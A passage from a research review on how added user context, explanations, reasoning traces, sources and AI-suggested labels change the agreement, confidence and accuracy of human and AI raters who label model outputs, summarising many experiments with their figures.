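| People, no context | 70.7% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| People, context for raters only | 75.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| People, context for raters and models | 76.0% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| AI raters, no context | 68.0% | 64.0% | 73.2% |
| AI raters, context for raters only | 78.3% | 74.6% | 81.0% |
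| AI raters, context for raters and models | 74.5% | 74.9% | 75.9% |

Malaviya and colleagues' headline result, that context raises agreement by 3 to 10 points, is for AI raters. Among human raters, agreement rose by 3 to 5 points in five of the six comparisons and by almost 9 in the other, the only statistically significant increase.

The percentages also overstate how consistent people were. Each figure is the average share of raters who gave the most common label for an item. Three people choosing between A and B by coin toss would score 75%, because all three match a quarter of the time and two of the three match otherwise. If they also answered "tie" a tenth of the time, they would score about 69%. So people without context agreed about as often as chance would predict, and people with context agreed somewhat more often. Their agreement was higher, at 77–83%, on items where one response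 satisfied more of the user's answers than the other.

Raters with context also followed a different procedure. Before giving an overall preference, they had to mark whether each response met each of the user's answers, while raters without context had no checklist. Some of the rise could come from raters having just tallied the same checklist.

Context changed which model human raters preferred only when the models had the context too. Without context, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When only the raters saw the context, Gemini still led, by 51% to 41%. When the models saw it as well, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. The order of Gemma and Jamba flipped in the same way. Because the models wrote different responses once they had the context, the reversal shows mainly that some models use information about a user better than others. With AI raters, by contrast, showing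 the context to the raters alone reversed the order in all three pairs.

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) rewrote coding problems to suit an imagined user, such as a beginner, and had AI judges choose between models from that user's point of view. In the beginner's comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, one model's win rate rose from 9% on the original prompts to 94% on the personalised ones. As a control, they also rewrote the prompts without personalising them, and the win rate was 8%. The reversal therefore came from the facts about the user and not merely from new wording.

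### Adding the earlier conversation

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) used real conversations in which one person asked for film recommendations and another supplied them. Raters judged one reply from each of 40 conversations. They judged relevance by deciding whether a recommended film fitted the user's request. They judged usefulness by rating how much the reply helped on a three-point scale, and for this they could also see the user's next message. Three people judged each reply in each condition. The table shows Cohen's kappa.

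| What raters saw of the earlier conversation | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request or stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters who saw no conversation history labeled more replies relevant. Siro and colleagues suggest that these raters had no reason to mark a reply down, since almost any film could suit a user whose tastes are unknown. If the raters who saw more of the conversation were right, missing context made the labels too generous, in addition to any random error it caused.

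A single message from the user worked about as well as the whole conversation. With only 40 conversations, the difference between 0.75 and 0.70 could easily be chance, but the single message clearly did not do much worse. Users in this dataset tended to state one preference early and stick to it, so raters didn't need most of the later conversation to judge relevance. The single message also gave raters less to read, and their attention is limited. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read while choosing between responses, found that they often don't finish the response they reject. But in conversations where users change their minds, the first request could be badly out of date.

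GPT-4's versions did worse than the user's own words, even though the model was given the conversation up to that point. Siro and colleagues attribute this to mistakes about the order of events and the loss of the user's way of speaking. Some raters also complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions.

Raters agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full history. The user's next message already showed their reaction, so raters did fairly well without any history, and the history sometimes contradicted that reaction. For example, the recommender might suggest a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might then say they planned to watch it. A rater who goes by the reply will call the suggestion useful, but one who notices the repetition may not.

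The labels also changed. Usefulness labels from raters with no history matched those from raters with full history on only 15% of items. Random labels would match about a third of the time if all three points on the scale were equally common. Raters within each group still agreed reasonably well, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.56. Where the two groups gave different labels, at least one group must have been wrong about how useful the reply was, and the error could not be detected from the agreement within that group.

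### What higher agreement proves

Neither Malaviya and colleagues nor Siro and colleagues measured accuracy or asked raters how confident they were. Siro and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of label quality but acknowledge that they had no ratings from the actual users. Malaviya and colleagues could not collect such ratings because their users were hypothetical.

Neither study measured confidence directly. The closest substitute is the share of comparisons that Malaviya and colleagues' raters called a tie. With context, people's majority votes produced more ties in five of the six comparisons, though we might expect fewer if context had only made people surer of themselves. Ties among AI raters almost disappeared. Ties are weak evidence about confidence, since someone can be very confident that two responses are equally good.

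Context can raise agreement substantially by making the question clearer. When *PairPref* spelled out a user's situation and asked two raters whether a stated preference applied to it, they agreed on 99% of 400 judgments, with a kappa of 0.985. The researchers had revised many of the situations beforehand, so this is close to the best case.

A shared cue can also make raters agree more, even if they learn nothing from it about what the user needs. A checklist might lead everyone to choose the response that meets more of its items, even if the user cared about only one. An AI system's suggested verdict can have the same effect.

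The third possibility is that the added context leads raters to share an error. In the coffee query, half the raters might picture a healthy user and choose A, while half picture someone with high blood pressure and choose B. Two raters would then agree half the time, and half the labels would suit the user in either case. If every rater is told that the user has high blood pressure and chooses B, agreement rises to 100%, whether or not the information is correct. All the labels suit the user if it is true, but none do if it is false or out of date.

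To tell these causes apart, researchers would need pairs for which the real user has already recorded a choice. They could randomly assign raters to receive no context, true facts about the user, or facts in the same format that are irrelevant to the query. Everyone who received facts would use the same checklist. If the irrelevant facts raised agreement as much as the true ones, the likely cause would be a shared cue. If only the true facts raised agreement, researchers could check whether the labels had improved by comparing them with the user's choices. More matches would suggest that the facts had made the question clearer, while fewer would suggest a shared error, such as everyone misreading the same fact.

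### Comparing outside raters with the user

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, ran nearly this test on web search. They asked paid raters to contribute queries from their own search histories. They showed each query's owner and five other raters two sets of ten results, and asked which set they would prefer if they were the user. In five experiments, the researchers had made one set worse on average, for example by swapping high-ranked results with lower-ranked ones, so they could measure the raters' accuracy.

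Owners picked the better set more often than other raters in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Owners averaged only 0.003 to 0.049 points more than other raters, where choosing the better set scored 1, no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse set scored −1. Even so, in two of the experiments, a developer would have needed over 40% fewer judgments from owners than from other raters to detect which set was better.

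Owners might have recognised results they had seen before. In one experiment, Chouldechova and Mease guarded against this by filling both sets, apart from the top result, with results from much further down Google's ranking. Owners were still significantly better. But owners know far more about their needs than a short note could tell another rater. So although the experiments show that knowing what the user wanted can improve accuracy, they don't show that a written description is enough to produce the gain.

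Sometimes even the whole conversation is not enough for raters to judge it as the user did. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, had people chat with a language model and rate the conversation, then gave 96 of the conversations to outside raters. These raters read each conversation in full, with instructions to judge it "as if they were the users". Users tended to prefer conversations in which they felt the model's style resembled their own, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.75 in the two types of conversation studied. The outside raters' judgments of that resemblance had no clear relation to the users' judgments. The outside raters also agreed poorly with one another. One user rated a conversation about moving house 1 out of 5, while three outside raters gave it an average of 3.67.

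### Labels that may record no preference

Users' labels can also change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when people judged responses to their own queries a second time, they chose the same response only 68% of the time. They repeated 34 of 46 choices (74%) when they had called one response "much better", but only 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, so that difference could be chance, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical responses are unlikely to explain all the switching.

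Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels record no preference. RLHF depends on raters having preferences and on the task measuring them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change almost at random when asked again months later. People also build preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into non-attitudes (answers with no preference behind them), preferences built on the spot, failures of measurement such as careless reading, and genuine preferences.

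They looked for these in two datasets of ratings. In one, they found 44 cases in which a person had given the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These cases were selected for inconsistency, so the 57% does not show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content people can have a preference about.

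The other dataset contains ratings of how harmful a request is. In 17% of cases where one person rated two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it. The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency does not cancel out. But the scale may explain part of the gap, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

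A defender of RLHF can reply that the standard preference model, Bradley-Terry, does not require stable choices. It treats a person who picks A over B 75% of the time as having a weak preference for A. If raters have no preference and choose at random, their labels split evenly and the reward model correctly learns a gap near zero between the scores of A and B. Such labels waste money and dilute the data, but they do not bias training.

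Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this for preferences that people construct from legitimate considerations. Their remaining objection concerns choices that vary with things that shouldn't matter, such as wording or the order of the responses. If most raters lean towards whichever response comes first, more labels will only make that bias look better supported, so the reply works for random variation but not for variation that raters share. More elaborate reward models can correct for shared biases, but only if developers know which biases to look for and collect the data to estimate them.

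Task information could make this problem better or worse. A follow-up answer about blood pressure draws attention to blood pressure, and a rater with no view of their own may build a preference around it. If the detail is irrelevant, every rater who sees it may lean the same way for no good reason. But a rater doesn't need a prior preference when the detail is true and relevant. Someone who has never thought about coffee can still work out which response better suits a person with high blood pressure. That label is right for that person but may be wrong for someone else, so a reward model that learns from it needs the same context.

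## Explanations and reasoning shown with an answer

An explanation is an argument that an answer is right, unlike facts about the user. Raters often read explanations even when nobody decided to supply them, because chatbots usually give reasons after an answer.

An explanation shown with an answer could help a rater find the step where the answer goes wrong, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. Early experiments mostly found the second effect. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Si and colleagues found much the same in a 2023 fact-checking study in which a language model wrote the explanations, though the study had only 16 people per condition. Several later experiments were much larger, and some measured confidence as well as accuracy.

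### Length and expressed certainty

Steyvers and colleagues showed each of 301 people a language model's answers to 40 questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some people saw GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and others saw GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it internally assigned to its answer. They picked questions from across the range of that confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

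The first 122 people saw the models' default explanations. These people's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 for each model, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The explanations therefore left out useful information, present in the models' confidence, about which answers to doubt. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

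The other 179 people saw explanations that varied in certainty and length. For example, one exam question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer, "velocity", came with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Each person saw a question only once, in one of these nine versions.

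Firmer wording made people more confident. They were also more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident after none. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if the true AUCs were the same as if they differed.

Both figures are lower than the roughly 0.59 for default explanations, probably because each answer appeared with all three levels of certainty, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Relying on phrases like "I am not sure" should therefore have lowered discrimination at every length, but that does not explain why 100 extra words of argument did not raise it.

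Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They kept only the judgments from people who had seen "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was below a lower threshold, "somewhat sure" when it was between that and an upper threshold, and "sure" when it was above the upper one. In these judgments, people's confidence was much better calibrated than with default explanations, and discrimination improved for all three models. This was a simulation, since no participant saw only matched wording. People who learned from experience that the wording was reliable might have relied on it more.

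Matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence did not improve people's own answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. With default or modified explanations, they were right about as often as the model (51% versus 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% versus 47% for PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The matched wording could lead people to doubt an answer, but they did not know enough to choose among the other three options.

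A rater who only has to mark an answer "correct" or "incorrect" does not face that problem. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is enough to reject it, so matched wording might well improve correctness labels. However, the rater would then mostly be passing on the model's confidence, which a developer with access to the model can read directly and more accurately. The rater would still miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

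### Explanations with and without sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation of up to 180 words, with links to three web pages, or with both. The researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend in each explanation, so right and wrong answers came with the same kind of argument. Participants gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

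| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average accuracy | Confidence when the AI was right | Confidence when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

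Without sources, an explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by 11 points when the AI was right and fell by almost 5 points when it was wrong. The fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors. Confidence rose in both cases. People rated how well Theta's explanations justified its answers at 5.51 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.52 for right ones.

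Average accuracy still rose by about three points. If people behaved the same way but the AI was right 90% of the time, explanations would produce an even larger gain, from about 63% to 72%. Yet a rater who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%. The improvement would come entirely from agreeing more often, while the share of errors that raters caught would fall from 22% to 17%. For developers who collect labels to find a model's mistakes, the share of errors caught matters more than average accuracy.

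Accuracy was low throughout because Kim and colleagues chose hard questions. They started with 32 questions based on surprising facts from children's books and kept 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. One asks whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Most people would say yes, but echidnas lay eggs too. On questions like this, a wrong answer often sounds more plausible than the right one. People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78%) than when it was right (67%). Explanations might do less harm when raters know enough to notice a mistake.

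Links to sources were the only addition that clearly helped people reject wrong answers. With links alone, people rejected 32% of wrong answers instead of 22%, and also accepted more right ones. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of that benefit. The links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, which is not always true of the sources chatbots provide.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. Those who opened a link took about two minutes instead of one, and caught 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The links may not explain all of that gap, because more careful people may have been more likely both to click and to be right. Links also raised average confidence by about as much as explanations did. Some participants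 wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so a rater can gain confidence without opening one.

In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT and then try the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as requests for sources or step-by-step explanations. People changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample was small, but the further information changed people's confidence more often than their answers, even though they chose what to request.

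### Visible contradictions

An explanation can reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting it. Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. One response said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People rejected 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the wrong answers to those three questions may have been easier to reject for other reasons. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, people still accepted 70% of the answers that had them.

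In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to check GPT-5's responses to 15 short reasoning problems, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. The researchers put errors in seven responses by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. A participant who followed the reasoning could therefore have seen that the conclusion contradicted it.

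Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones, based on a statistical model of their judgments. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough reasoning to engage the reader but not enough to overwhelm them. Seven wrong responses are thin evidence for this. The researchers sorted the responses into three groups by word count afterwards, and the responses ranged only from 42 to 150 words. With two or three wrong responses in a typical group, one obvious error could have produced the higher rate for medium responses. The researchers also did not measure confidence or include a group that saw only the conclusions.

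The low detection rates are more informative than the differences between lengths. Even in the best group, participants missed almost half of the errors, although everything they needed was on the screen. Some wrote that the reasoning was fine but the conclusion switched at the end, so the contradictions were noticeable. More often, participants accepted the conclusion.

### Reasoning traces and summaries

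Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Some developers show users the full trace, while others show a summary. A trace gives raters another explanation to read, often a very long one. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but research has found that it can be unreliable.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the US law school admission test and let them chat with an AI system as much as they liked. One group received only the AI's answers, a second received a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third received the full reasoning trace before each answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI would get five right and five wrong.

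| Measure | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average confidence per problem, out of 100 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| Trust in the AI system, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

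The group that saw answers alone and the group that also saw summaries can be compared directly, since both used GPT-5. Summaries did not help people solve more problems or recognise which of their solutions were right, but they made people trust the AI system more. Confidence was also slightly higher with summaries, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who saw full traces solved fewer problems but were just as confident, so they were the most overconfident group. The traces may not be the cause, because this group differed in two other ways. GPT-5's full traces are not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored the same on these ten problems, but one may have been harder to follow or less helpful in conversation. They also hid the model's answer behind a button to make people engage with the reasoning first,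 and some people may have answered before pressing it. The result is still a reason to be wary of showing raters raw traces.

All three groups were overconfident, including the people who saw only answers, who thought they had solved almost eight problems when they had solved about six. Their average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 they would have received by stating 50% confidence every time. Most of the overconfidence in the trace and summary groups would therefore have been present without any explanation, as it was for some tasks in Fischhoff and Slovic's experiments.

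People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more while working with the AI were more confident, but their confidence was less well calibrated. Asking raters how carefully they use AI would therefore not have identified the reliable ones. Participants' descriptions of what they did are more useful. About a fifth of the full-trace group said they worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's reasoning, while over a third mostly asked the AI for answers and followed them.

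Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati set a task closer to a rater's in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They asked people with a high-school education to judge whether an AI system's answers to difficult Indian engineering entrance exam questions were right. The participants knew some mathematics and science but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

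| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures do not support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, as we would expect if traces were informative. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance more for right answers than for wrong ones. But each group made only about 200 judgments, and accuracy differences of six or seven points could easily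 be chance, so the study cannot show that traces help. It also gives little reason to think that they hurt.

The study does show why raters' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes to 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but to only 57% of the traces, which the answering model had produced while working out its answer. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). A developer who kept the explanations that raters liked best could end up choosing the most persuasive ones.

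The two studies leave the effect of full traces unsettled. In the larger study, scores fell with full traces, but the model and the interface also changed. The smaller study used the same answers in every group and found a possible gain from full traces. Neither study found that summaries made much difference to accuracy.

### Persuasive wording and placebo text

If explanations work mainly by persuasion, more persuasive ones should change judgments more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class, using a table of facts about that individual. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely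 persuasive explanation.

People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which may explain why accuracy did not improve even though the AI was fairly accurate.

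Marusich and colleagues found no evidence that explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. One reason may be that participants, unlike most raters, learned after every choice whether they had been right. The explanations also only connected the prediction to some of the facts participants already had in the table. They were therefore redundant, except in so far as GPT-4o was better than participants at identifying which facts mattered.

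A placebo explanation takes this further by removing the relevant content. If it raises confidence as much as a real explanation, the presence of text must be causing the increase. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran such a test on forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They saw the data alone, with an explanation of that forecast, or with an explanation of a different week's forecast.

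The judges in this study were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so its results are not direct evidence about human raters, though they matter to developers who use language models to produce labels. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Accuracy was 45%, 48% and 46% respectively, with no significant differences.

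In another of Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, the same two models had to flag forecasts based on corrupted data. They caught 30% of these forecasts without explanations and 15% with them. The explanations gave plausible accounts of the corrupted figures, which the models seem to have treated as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

There is a good argument that explanations can help, and it also accounts for many of the failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues made the case in 2023 in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat checking an AI system's answer as a choice with costs and benefits. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, similarly argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that most explanations do not. The combined argument goes like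 this:

1. A rater who sees an AI system's answer can accept it as it stands or check it.
2. Raters check when they expect the benefit to be worth the time and effort.
3. Some explanations make checking much cheaper than it would be without them.
4. Checking one of these explanations reveals whether the answer is wrong.
5. Such explanations will therefore lead raters to check more often and accept fewer wrong answers.

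The second premise is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose a rater earns 25 cents per correct judgment, as in the study by Palod and colleagues, and values their time at $12 an hour. The rater thinks that 20% of the answers are wrong and that a check would always show whether an answer is right. Accepting an answer unchecked would then lose 25 cents one time in five, so a check is worth 5 cents, or 15 seconds of the rater's time. The rater will accept the answer unchecked if checking means spending three minutes solving the problem from scratch, but will check it if an explanation cuts that time to ten seconds.

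But the explanation may also change how likely the rater thinks an error is. Suppose a fluent argument lowers that estimate from 20% to 10%. A check is then worth only 7.5 seconds of the rater's time, less than the ten seconds it takes, so the rater skips it even though the explanation has made checking 18 times faster. Real raters don't calculate like this, and conscientious ones will check anyway, but the two effects do oppose each other. The argument based on checking time covers only the first effect. Steyvers and colleagues and Kim and colleagues measured a rise in confidence, which is evidence of the second.

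Whether the third and fourth premises hold depends on the task, and a maze is the best case. Suppose that only one of several exits can be reached from the start, and an AI system picks exit B. Without an explanation, the rater has to search the maze, but if the system draws its route, the rater only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. If exit B is wrong, any line to it must cross a wall, so a rater who follows the whole line will find the error. Checking takes little effort and no expertise. In experiments with mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that easily checked explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard. On easy mazes, people could check the answer well enough without help.

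A mathematical proof has the same structure but takes more work to check. A false statement has no valid proof, so any proof of one must contain a bad step, but that step can be hard to find. In a well-known trick proof that 1 equals 2, the author assumes that a = b and later divides both sides by a − b, which is zero. Someone who knows the trick will spot the bad line in seconds, while someone who doesn't may see only ordinary algebra. In a long proof, a reader who skips one step could miss the only mistake. The third premise therefore holds for experts reading short proofs but fails for many of the people who would judge long ones. Checking takes less work when a proof is in a formal language that software can check, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

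A model can also reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, so a rater who rejects every answer with a flawed reasoning trace will reject some right ones. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between the correctness of a trace and the correctness of its answer.

The fourth premise usually fails for historical claims. One question in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The answer is now yes, because Paris hosted in 1900, 1924 and 2024, and Tokyo in 1964 and 2021. Suppose a model's answer is no, with the explanation that Paris hosted in 1924 and 2024 and Tokyo in 1964 and 2021. Every date is right and the conclusion follows from them, but the explanation omits the 1900 Games. A rater who doesn't already know about those Games can't find the error by reading the explanation carefully. A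 link to a list of host cities would make the claim easy to check, but the rater would have to open it.

These differences fit the experimental results fairly well. Kim and colleagues asked about facts like the Olympic dates, and explanations mainly increased agreement while sources helped people catch errors. The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used are closer to proofs, but participants mostly could not check them, and the results were mixed. Friedman and colleagues' short reasoning problems should have been closer to the maze, since participants needed only to compare the conclusion with the reasoning above it. The participants' low detection rates suggest that many people will skip even an easy check or get it wrong, although the study cannot show whether the reasoning helped because it had no group that saw only conclusions.

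Developers can test the fourth premise before they pay for any labels by using Kim and colleagues' method of asking a model to defend both the right and the wrong answer. If careful readers with plenty of time cannot tell which defense belongs to the right answer, showing one of them will not help a hurried rater find errors.

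## Suggested verdicts compared with raw evidence

An AI system can suggest a label for the rater to confirm, which developers like because it looks like less work than choosing one from scratch. Alternatively, the system can show raters only the evidence it found and leave the conclusion to them. Most experiments have tested only suggested labels, but one series from Google DeepMind compared them with quoted evidence on the same task.

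### Raters who review suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 labels from 410 people for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main experiment, raters read quotations from conversations about Covid-19 in New York and ticked whichever of 20 themes each one mentioned, such as advice from family or mistrust of vaccines. Some raters worked alone. Others saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked, either listed under the quotation or already highlighted on the form. In each condition, five people labeled each of 200 quotations, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

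Raters working alone chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. Raters who saw GPT-4's picks chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. They also reported more confidence, but they gave only one confidence rating for the whole task, so nobody can tell whether they were more confident in their good labels than in their bad ones.

The suggestions did not save time. Raters spent an average of 54 seconds on a quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though part of the difference may come from an extra question for assisted raters about how helpful the suggestions were. Suggestions did save time in a video labeling study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), where they cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds.

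Schroeder and colleagues then used the raters' labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about New Yorkers. Unassisted raters found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotations, and assisted raters found it in 19.

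The assisted labels could still be better, since Schroeder and colleagues had no independent gold labels to check them against. With 20 themes to consider, a rater can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may serve as a reminder. A second group saw suggestions from another language model, Llama 3.1, and comparing the two groups' labels would help to distinguish reminding from copying. If the suggestions only reminded raters of themes that were really there, both groups should produce much the same labels, whereas if raters were copying, each group's labels should resemble those of its own model.

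*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence separately for each judgment. The researchers asked 124 people to each label three short news items as left, center or right and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then saw an AI system's label with an explanation and answered again. The reference label for each item was the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to the item's publisher. The AI system's labels matched the reference labels in about half of the cases.

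| | AI matched the reference label | AI did not match it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who matched it before seeing the AI's label | 68% | 26% |
| Participants who matched it afterwards | 76% | 18% |
| Average rise in confidence, on the seven-point scale | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Participants moved 19 labels to the reference label and 19 away from it, so they matched it 47% of the time both before and after. Their confidence rose, and so did their agreement with each other, from 0.18 to 0.28 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. They changed only 51 of their 372 labels, so much of the extra confidence probably came from labels they kept.

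Wang and colleagues had no group that took a second look without the AI system. Rereading an item might raise confidence by itself, whether or not the AI's label was right. The reference labels are also rough, because a left-leaning publisher can print a neutral paragraph. Two trained researchers independently labeled the 60 items and matched the publisher's leaning on 90% and 82% of them. Some participants who moved away from the reference label may have judged the item well.

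### Which wrong suggestions raters accept

Raters catch some wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. On each screen, raters saw a table with a suggested value and judged whether the value was correct. Beck and colleagues scored seven screens per person, four of them with errors. A rater who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%, and the average score was about 67%.

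Raters caught 82% of errors in which the suggested number had a wrong digit and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong row or column of the table. They caught only 31% when the number came from the right place but broke one of the reporting rules printed on the screen. A rater can find a misplaced number by looking it up, but has to understand the rule to see that a correctly copied number should not count. This fits the account that people catch the errors that take little effort to check.

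As that account predicts, raters rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more work. Beck and colleagues asked half the raters to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These raters rejected fewer of both the wrong and the right suggestions, and were about as accurate overall as the others. A form that asks for a reason or a correction only after a rejection therefore biases the labels towards whatever the AI system suggested.

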